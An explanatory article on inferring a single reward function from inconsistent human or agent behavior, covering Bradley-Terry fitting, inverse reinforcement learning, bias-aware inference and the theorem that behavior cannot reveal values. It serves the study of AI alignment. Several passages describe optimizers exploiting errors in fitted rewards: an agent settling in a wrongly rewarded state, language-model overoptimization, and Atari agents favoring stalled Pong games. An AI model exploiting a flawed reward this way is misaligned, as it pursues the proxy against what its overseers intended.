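# Fitting one consistent reward function to inconsistent behavior, and how it fails outside the cases it was fitted to

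## What it means to fit one objective to inconsistent behavior

Fitting a reward function to behavior means finding a rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome, such that an agent seeking high numbers would act much as the observed agent does. Economists infer preferences from choices this way, roboticists teach machines from human demonstrations, and AI developers train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. A fitted reward is a single consistent reward function chosen because it reproduces the observed behavior well. But people, animals and AI systems are often inconsistent agents, meaning that no single reward function explains their choices without error. They may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choose differently when the wording or timing changes.

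Circular preferences exist but seem to be uncommon. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* found doses of three odors for which nematode worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 university students compared motives in pairs. About 60% gave fully consistent answers, and the average violation rate was 4%, although one student's was 55%. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes such violations as relatively scarce. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the language model GPT-4-Turbo showed circular preferences when judging other models' answers, generally more so when the competing models were close in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse.

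### Reward, policy and regret

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat set to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule, such as "turn the heater on below 70°F", that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

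Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual way is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The expected discounted total under a policy π is its expected return:

J(π) = expected value of [ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

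Regret is how far a policy π falls short of the best policy available, max J − J(π), with both terms measured in true reward. Without a true reward, regret is undefined.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behavior. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's recorded behavior, given a description of the environment. In a well-known application, engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers.

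Imitation learning uses the same kind of record but trains a policy directly to do what the demonstrator did in each state, without inferring a reward. One reason to infer a reward first is the hope that it will still work in a changed environment where a copied policy would fail. Chatbot developers also fit a reward, in the form of a neural network called a reward model that scores pieces of text. They fit it to human judgments, usually of which of two answers is better, and then train a language model to write answers that score highly.

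### Two models of imperfect choice

Even a consistent agent slips now and then, so a researcher who infers a reward also has to assume a behavioral model, a rule that links the agent's reward function to its actions. The usual assumption in IRL is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over all available actions b

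Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) writes the same rule in terms of each action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus that of the best action. This leaves the probabilities unchanged. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks actions with high Q-values. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. At β = 1, an action with a Q-value one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

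*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann rule by arguing that it is the most random of all choice rules that achieve a given satisfactory average reward, so it builds in no further assumption about how the agent chooses. That makes it a reasonable default for an analyst who knows nothing about the agent's mistakes, but a less reasonable one for people, because psychologists know a good deal about the mistakes people make. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points to framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudging of small probabilities. These errors are systematic, so more data will not average them away.

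For choices between two options the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It gives each option i a score u(i) and sets

P(i over j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j))) = σ(u(i) − u(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this is the Boltzmann rule for pairs with β set to 1. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The difference u(i) − u(j) equals the log-odds of choosing i over j, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their choice probabilities.

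To fit a reward model, developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved what this procedure finds when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. It finds the scores whose predicted choice shares lie closest to the observed ones in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. For two probability distributions P and Q,

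KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

### A cycle of three options

Suppose an analyst records 100 of an agent's choices for each pair of options, and the agent picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 60%. A then wins 70 + 40 = 110 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 100 and C wins 90.

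The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are the ones whose predicted totals match these. B is exactly in the middle, so the scores are a, 0 and −a. A's total requires σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.1, which gives a ≈ 0.13.

| Comparison | Agent's choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

No other scores would do better, because the score differences around the cycle, u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A), must add up to zero, while the agent's log-odds of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41 add up to about 2.1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. When they do not, the fit in effect discards the circular part and keeps the rest. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues,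 2026) explains the same limit by counting. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n options but only n−1 free scores, so a hundred options give 4,950 choice probabilities and 99 numbers to describe them with.

An optimizer that maximizes the fitted reward picks A every time. Offered A or C, the agent itself usually takes C.

A group of people who are each consistent can also produce the percentages in the table. Suppose 40% of the group rank the options A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Their pooled votes match the table exactly. Reward models for chatbots pool many people's judgments in this way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists agreement rates from several projects, ranging from 63% to 77%, between annotators or between annotators and researchers. Standard methods treat the disagreement as noise around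 one shared opinion.

### Misfit, wrong extension and magnified error

The gap between the last two columns of the table is misfit, meaning the fitted reward fails to reproduce the choices it was fitted to. The cause is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioral model and how the agent actually chooses. The misfit in this example is severe. The average KL divergence between the agent's choices and the prediction is 0.082 bits per comparison, and predicting 50% for every comparison would give only slightly more, 0.089 bits.

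A single set of scores can fit real data much better than it fits the A-B-C example. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, and found a circular component that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.008) and that no set of scores for the 32 models could produce. Yet the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, about a twenty-fifth of the loss in the A-B-C example. The evidence for the circular component also weakens, to p = 0.06, if ties count as half a win for each side. On data like these, someone who checked only how well the scores match the recorded votes would find little wrong.

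Even a small misfit can be harmful, because the ranking can depend on which questions the analyst asked. If the A-C comparison made up more than half of the data in the example, with the other two pairs sharing the rest equally, the fit would put C on top and A at the bottom, even though the agent had not changed. Xing also constructs a case in which the majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the fitted ranking is still wrong. Three answers have true values 2, 1 and 0. Judges easily see that the middle answer is better than the worst one and choose it 88% of the time, but the merits of the best answer are hard to notice, so it wins only 60% of its comparisons with either rival. The fit puts the middle answer first because its large margin over the worst answer outweighs its narrow loss to the best.

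Wrong extension can happen even without misfit. Suppose the analyst never asked about A and C. Scores of 0.85, 0 and −0.85 then reproduce the two recorded percentages exactly, but they predict that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The analyst could not have detected this error from the data. The fit is perfect on typical cases (situations drawn from the same distribution as the data) and wrong off-distribution (in situations that are rare or absent in the data). More data of the same kind may not help, because Skalse and colleagues show that several reward functions can match the same data equally well even when the data are unlimited. Those functions may be interchangeable for one use and disagree in another.

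The remaining problem is that optimization magnifies errors. In the A-B-C example, the fitted scores of A and C differ by 0.27, which as a forecast means a modest lean toward A. A maximizer using the same scores always chooses A, because it picks the highest score however small the margin.

A three-state example in Van Roy's (2025) lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, shows that the damage can be far larger with more states. An agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, passes through a middle state with a reward of −1, collects a large prize in a final state, and returns to waiting. If the prize is 100 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the waiting state at each step, a full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the fitted reward is correct except in the middle state, where it gives 5, perhaps because people approve of being one step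 from the prize. An agent that keeps completing the circuit spends only about one step in a hundred there, so the error is barely noticeable in typical behavior. But staying in the middle state forever earns 5 per step in fitted reward, against about 1 for completing the circuit. An agent that optimizes the fitted reward therefore stays in the middle state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get.

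The optimizer moved toward the one place where the fitted reward was wrong, so optimization itself took it off-distribution. With language models, developers worry about overoptimization, the stage at which the fitted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. A common precaution is a KL budget, a limit on how far training may move the policy from its starting point. (An optimizer that begins by choosing evenly among A, B and C and ends by always choosing A has moved log 3, or about 1.1 nats.) Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model.

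The percentages don't determine how much the A-B-C agent loses if a machine always chooses A for it. If the agent truly ranks A first and takes C over A by mistake, it loses nothing. If it really wants C, it gets the wrong option every time. If it has no underlying ranking, its regret is undefined, and the most one can say for A is that every option usually loses to some other and A loses by the narrowest margin, 60 to 40, while B and C each lose 70 to 30.

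Researchers draw three different conclusions from such cases. Defenders of fitting regard the fitted reward as a useful approximation that a machine can optimize and apply in new settings, and they expect better behavioral models and data to reduce its errors. Skeptics argue that you cannot tell an agent's values from its mistakes by behavior alone, so a reward that fits the behavior very well may still misrepresent the values. Critics of the single objective object to how people use the fitted reward, even when the fit is good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, and Van Roy suggests that a machine keep learning about the reward and ask before it acts when it is unsure and the stakes are high. The disagreement is partly philosophical, about whether an inconsistent agent has a true reward and whether its choices could ever reveal it.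 Proof and experiment can address the other part, which is how much harm a close match on typical cases can rule out once the situation is new or the optimizer is strong.

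## The case for fitting a reward function

People who defend fitting a reward function usually start by arguing that it is often much shorter than a full description of the behavior it leads to, and that a planner can reuse it when circumstances change. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this argument in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the explanation that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can spoil a copied policy, while the agent's goals stay the same.

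Suppose a hiker always takes a ten-minute cliff path instead of a fourteen-minute road. She slips on the path once in a hundred trips, and she minds a slip as much as 100 extra minutes of walking. With that risk included, the path is equivalent to 11 minutes of walking on average, which is still better than the road. In winter, ice raises the chance of slipping to one in ten, and the path becomes equivalent to 20 minutes. A machine that has her reward function recalculates and takes the road, while a machine that copied her summer policy keeps taking the path.

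The recalculation works only if the machine is roughly right about how bad a slip is for her, measured in minutes. Her summer walks show only that the figure is below 400, so a machine that set it at 30 would match all her summer choices and still take the icy path.

Ng and Russell knew that many rewards fit the same behavior. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that a reward must meet to make an observed policy π optimal. For every state s and every alternative action a,

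Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

Here V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under the observed policy. In words, the action the agent took must lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because every state is then worth nothing. Ng and Russell therefore picked, from the rewards that pass, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse policies.

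### Matching a demonstrator without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get good behavior without settling which reward is the true one. They could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down how much a safe following distance should count against speed or lane position. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one, with unknown weights w:

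R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its feature totals μ(π), meaning the average discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects. Two shoppers who fill their baskets with the same goods pay the same bill, whatever the prices are. Here the features are the goods and the unknown weights are the prices. If the learner's totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, and the absolute weights add up to no more than 1, then

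|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε

This holds for every w, so the learner earns nearly as much true reward as the demonstrator even if nobody finds out what the true reward is.

The algorithm finds such a policy by looking for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin shrinks to ε. If the features leave out part of the true reward, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to the largest amount of reward they miss in any one state.

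The proof doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal, or even consistent, because an inconsistent agent also has feature totals. But it assumes that there is a true reward to measure performance by, and it guarantees only that performance will match the demonstrator's, mistakes included.

Abbeel and Ng tried the method on a grid of 16,384 cells in which the reward depended only on which of 64 blocks the agent was in. A policy for that grid needs an action for each cell, whereas the reward needs just 64 numbers. Their learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than direct copying needed. In a driving simulator, two minutes of driving were enough to reproduce each of five styles, including one in which the driver tried to hit other cars. But with the simulator's 15 features, their theorem requires about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee,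 with 95% confidence, that the learner's return falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than 10% of the largest possible return.

The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the demonstration took place. On a different road, two drivers whose totals matched may differ, so it matters whether the weights are right. In one of the five styles, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into those in the way. The fitted weights gave the middle lane 0.81 and collisions a small positive value, 0.009, although this driver was not trying to hit anyone. The error made little difference on the original highway, since the learner crashed about as often as the demonstrator. But on a road empty except for one parked car, a planner using those weights would, other things being equal, score hitting it above avoiding it.

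### Allowing for imperfect drivers

Real demonstrators take wrong turns, and then there may be no reward under which their behavior is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Matching feature totals still works, but many different mixtures of policies match them, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the most random distribution over paths that still has the demonstrator's feature totals. Any other choice, they argued, would favor some paths for reasons that the features do not supply. When actions have predictable results, their rule gives each path ζ the probability

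P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Σ exp(w·f(ζ′)), summing over all possible paths ζ′

where f(ζ) counts the features along the path. The fitting procedure raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model predicts, and lowers it in the opposite case. When the two agree, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths instead of single actions, which can change the probabilities it assigns. Suppose a driver can reach a destination by three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same street. The path version gives each route a probability of one third. The action version splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that starts on its own street gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

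Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, covering road types, speeds, lanes and turns, and fitted one set of weights for all the drivers. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips they had left out of the fitting.

| Method | Average overlap with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% overlap |
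|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing fitted | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Reward that beats alternatives by a margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule, action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The same weights worked for every destination, which a stored route could not do, so this is a modest form of transfer. The method beat predicting the fastest route by about six percentage points, but nearly half the trips still left the predicted route for more than a tenth of their length. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls a later version of the method, which handles chance outcomes better, the most popular formulation of IRL.

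### Building known biases into the inference

Maximum entropy treats every departure from the best path as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that this can get a person's values wrong even when the predictions are good. For example, someone might smoke every day, wish to quit and regret each cigarette. A model that allows only for random slips would predict the smoking well but represent the person as wanting to smoke. Their method instead includes known biases in the behavioral model and infers the biases and preferences together.

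One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and one-day steps, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, it takes the $100 instead. The exponential discounting used in most reinforcement learning never produces this reversal, because each extra step multiplies the reward by the same γ.

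In the main example, Alice sets off toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, so her route was inefficient whether she wanted donuts or the cafe. The route makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically and is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind.

As an invented example, suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 22. The closer donut shop is 5 steps from the start and the cafe is 9. After 5 steps, the route to the cafe passes within a step of the other donut shop. At the start, Alice values the cafe at 22/10 = 2.2 and the closer donut shop at 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so she heads for the cafe. When she is one step from the other donut shop, she values the donut at 10/2 = 5 and the cafe at 22/5 = 4.4, so she goes in. If the cafe were worth less than 16.7, she would have gone straight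 to the closer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 25, she would have walked on to the cafe. Ending up in the donut shop on the way to the cafe is therefore evidence that she values the cafe about twice as much as a donut.

A second character, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. With the same numbers, an 11-step detour to the cafe is worth 22/12 ≈ 1.8 to her at the start, still more than the closer donut shop is worth.

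Other explanations also fit. Alice may not have known that the closer branch was open, or she may be very erratic. Evans and colleagues' program gives each explanation a probability instead of picking one.

In one experiment, the program and 50 human judges were given three walks by the same person. Two ended at a donut shop, and one took the long way round to the cafe. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, while a version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of the judges, 27 (54%) chose the cafe and 23 chose donuts. This is compatible with an even split, so the agreement with the program's 59% is weak evidence that people reason as it does. The result is better evidence that people don't simply assume that someone most values what they most often choose, since nearly all the judges would then have answered donuts.

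In another experiment, 71 people explained a single walk in their own words, knowing nothing about the walker. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the same three explanations highest. Comparing the program with human judges is a limited test, because both may make the same mistakes about other people, and Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better one. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) applies a similar idea to simulations in which a machine works with a person without being given that person's discount rate. Its formula also covers consistent people, because hyperbolic discounting with a small enough rate behaves much like exponential discounting.

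### Separating the chooser's inconsistency from the formula's error

Economists who fit utility functions to purchases want to know whether a bad fit is due to the shopper's inconsistency or to the wrong choice of formula. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, found a way to measure each. They start from a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, which treats choosing a bundle of goods as revealing a preference for it over everything else the shopper could have afforded. Under this theorem, some utility function explains all of a shopper's choices if and only if these revealed preferences contain no cycles. When there are cycles, economists can still look for the utility function that contradicts the choices least.

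Their measure, the Money Metric Index, counts the money that a shopper wasted according to a candidate utility function. Suppose she has $100, two goods cost $1 each, and she buys 64 of one and 36 of the other. If the candidate function multiplies the two quantities, her purchase has a utility of 64 × 36 = 2,304. She could have had the same utility from 48 of each, for $96, so according to this function she wasted 4% of her budget. The index combines such percentages over all n of her choices:

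I = √( Σ (1 − vᵢ)² / n )

where vᵢ is the share of the budget that would have been enough for choice i, here 0.96.

Halevy and colleagues proved that the lowest value of the index over all well-behaved utility functions equals a measure of inconsistency that the economist Hal Varian had proposed, which is based on how far one must shrink the budgets to make the cycles disappear. No utility function can do better than that. If a simple formula does worse, the difference is the formula's own error:

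misfit = the chooser's inconsistency + the formula's error

They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people divided money between two assets. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to. The formula had two parameters, one for aversion to risk and one for the extra weight a person gives to the better or the worse outcome. It fitted one inconsistent participant better than one who was perfectly consistent. The formula fitted the consistent participant's choices badly, with a misfit of 13.2%, all of it due to the formula's error. The inconsistent participant violated consistency 114 times, but the misfit was only 5.6%, about half of it due to the inconsistency.

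In a new experiment with 203 people, mostly undergraduates, the formula's error accounted for more than 90% of the misfit in about three quarters of them, and their own inconsistency accounted for the rest. This supports the defenders' hope that better models will reduce the error, at least for simple choices like these.

The new experiment also tested predictions. After each person had made 22 choices, a computer fitted the formula in two ways, by minimizing wasted money and by non-linear least squares, which minimizes the distance between predicted and actual choices. It then offered the person nine pairs of portfolios, one safe and one risky, for which the two fits predicted different choices. The money-based fit was right in 986 of 1,827 choices, or 54.0%, more than chance would be likely to produce (p = 0.0004). Among the 29 people whom both fits described as seeking risk in some situations,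 it was right 62.5% of the time. Because the pairs were selected to make the fits disagree, these percentages don't measure how often either fit is right in general.

The pairs mattered because budget choices can hide differences in preference. Halevy and colleagues constructed two simulated people with different utility functions who would make identical choices from all 22 budgets. They also give an example in which two choices contradict each other but their measure of inconsistency is zero, and *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) classes the measure as inaccurate. Later evidence on prediction is encouraging. Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, compared a popular simple formula for choice under risk with a much more flexible method and found that the formula predicted choices almost as well.

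### Doing better than the demonstrator

A machine that knows what someone is trying to do can avoid their mistakes. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that most IRL methods lose this advantage because they look for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal. Their method, T-REX, needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. It fits a neural network reward function to the ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring each demonstration by its total predicted reward. A reinforcement learning agent then maximizes the fitted reward.

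They tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents and with the score hidden from the network. Four of the games show the range of results:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Copying the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as high in four, though each figure is the best of three training runs. According to Brown and colleagues, no earlier IRL method had clearly outdone its demonstrator on problems this complex without extra help. These runs used perfect rankings, taken from the true game scores. With rankings from paid workers, who ordered between 63% and 88% of video pairs correctly, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

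Some of these successes came despite a poor fit. In Breakout and four other games, the fitted reward correctly predicted which new games were better than any demonstration. In Q*bert it predicted poorly, but the agent still scored highly because it discovered a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong the fitted reward favored long games without a clear winner. In Hero the agent scored nothing, although the demonstrator had scored thousands.

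### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, accepts that people's preferences are contradictory, changeable and incomplete, but still wants to combine them into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute, which interviewed him about the plan, describes it as a kind of IRL that aims for an "adequate" utility function. The plan starts from partial preferences, which are people's mental comparisons of two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person feels. An AI would group similar partial preferences, extend each group to situations the person has never considered, and add up the results by weight, so that contradictory preferences lead to a compromise. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wishing to be more generous, and these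 raise or lower the weights. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the procedure as working from the top level down and being updated after each level.

Armstrong wants a utility function for its stability rather than its elegance. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, perhaps as people gain the power to modify themselves, and he thinks utility functions are much more stable under such changes than other kinds of preference. He would rather choose a stable result deliberately than let inconsistent preferences drift into one. He also repeats the older argument that a utility function is easy to transfer between agents or situations.

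Armstrong accepts that the result is partly a choice. He and Sören Mindermann had proved that behavior alone cannot establish what an agent prefers, even with a bias toward simple explanations, so any method needs an assumption from outside the data. Armstrong assumes that the comparisons in people's mental models count as their preferences. No fact about the world requires that definition, and other sensible ways of weighting and adding the preferences would produce other utility functions. He finds this acceptable because he is looking for a function that avoids disasters, and he hopes that many different ones would. For example, an AI that knew only that people dislike pain might put an end to human relationships, which are sometimes painful. But most people would also hate total loneliness, and a sum that includes that preference would count strongly against ending relationships.

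Extending preferences to unfamiliar situations is the hardest step. Someone may value happy experiences but not know how to tell whether a strange physical system is having them. Armstrong agreed at the time that standard machine learning could not solve this, and he proposed giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations. He later worked on the problem under the name "concept extrapolation". AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) illustrates it with a program that has learned to recognize hot dogs and is then shown a new combination of sausage and bread. The old pictures may not settle whether this is a hot dog, much as the hiker's summer walks don't settle how much she minds slipping.

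## The case that behavior cannot reveal what the agent values

Armstrong's plan starts from the comparisons people make in their heads because he had concluded that no record of their behavior could be enough to reveal what they value. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because real analysts have far less to go on, but he considers even this version wide open.

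His reason is that accuracy can no longer guide the choice of model. Researchers normally choose the model that predicts best, and nothing predicts better than the table. But a machine that follows the table does exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine what to keep and what to drop. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

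*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) discusses an experiment that shows why the table cannot supply that model. The last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. Most people would call that a mistake, but someone who liked paying prices close to the last number they saw would behave the same way. Even a complete table of purchases would not show which explanation was right.

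Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers fit that description. For designing a city or running a company, he doubts that listing the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than modeling their behavior completely. Looking to biology doesn't help either, because the best guess at what the brain optimizes, if it optimizes anything, is reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

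*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models copy human biases even when their training text labels the behavior as biased, so a scientific report of a bias may make a model more prone to it. That text contains the information needed to separate the mistake from the preference, but a model can predict what people do without using it.

### One behavior, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this worry as a theorem. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. A planner is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The person's behavior is the policy π = p(R). The analyst knows π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) that produce it.

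Every reward function belongs to such a pair. Choose any R at all, and let the planner be the rule "ignore the reward and do π". The proof takes one line, and it means that behavior alone rules out no reward function whatsoever. Three of the pairs that fit any behavior are especially simple:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
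| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and does it anyway |
| Does π regardless of the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |

Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another explanation that fits the same behavior. Suppose a woman wants health and friendship (reward R) and pursues them imperfectly (planner p). Define a planner −p that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so her behavior fits equally well with a wish for illness and loneliness that she is very bad at fulfilling.

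A machine that knows only the behavior can't protect itself by acting cautiously. For any reward R and any policy π, the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to a fixed amount:

[max J − J(π)] + [J(π) − min J] = max J − min J, with every term measured in R

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half the gap between the best and worst policies. If the machine chooses R to make that gap as large as possible, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward compatible with the behavior is at least half the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

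This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when the analyst knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the milder kind. If an agent follows the Boltzmann rule, the reward r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s) reproduces its behavior exactly. This reward differs from the true one by the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current state, and the difference can lead to wrong predictions once the environment changes. Experiments that change the environment can help expose this error, but they need not help when the planner is unknown, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the person does in every state.

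### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists also face endless explanations for any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. To take invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for a person's behavior is 1,000,000 bits long, and an instruction to run a planner on a reward takes 100 bits. No planner and reward that produce the behavior can total less than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction would give a program for the behavior shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The pair in which she wants nothing needs the program for her behavior plus perhaps 100 bits to say "ignore the reward, which is zero", so it is within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair.

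They proved that, in any programming language where such instructions are short, the three pairs in the table are among the simplest available and the mirror image is about as simple as the sensible pair. They conjecture, with informal support but no proof, that the sensible pair is more complicated than those in the table. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for instance that irrelevant numbers affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

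These points show that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behavior is complicated too. If the brain really does produce behavior by pursuing goals with a biased planner, the sensible pair might be the shortest program for that behavior. The pairs in the table would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain the behavior. Even a slight difference could matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so 100 extra bits make it about 10³⁰ times less likely. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, complained that the allowance for short instructions could be large and that the submitted paper had not justified its assumption about the sensible pair, but later found the explanation of that assumption convincing. Another reviewer objected that the paper contained no human data, and that existing methods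 perform well enough without recovering the true reward.

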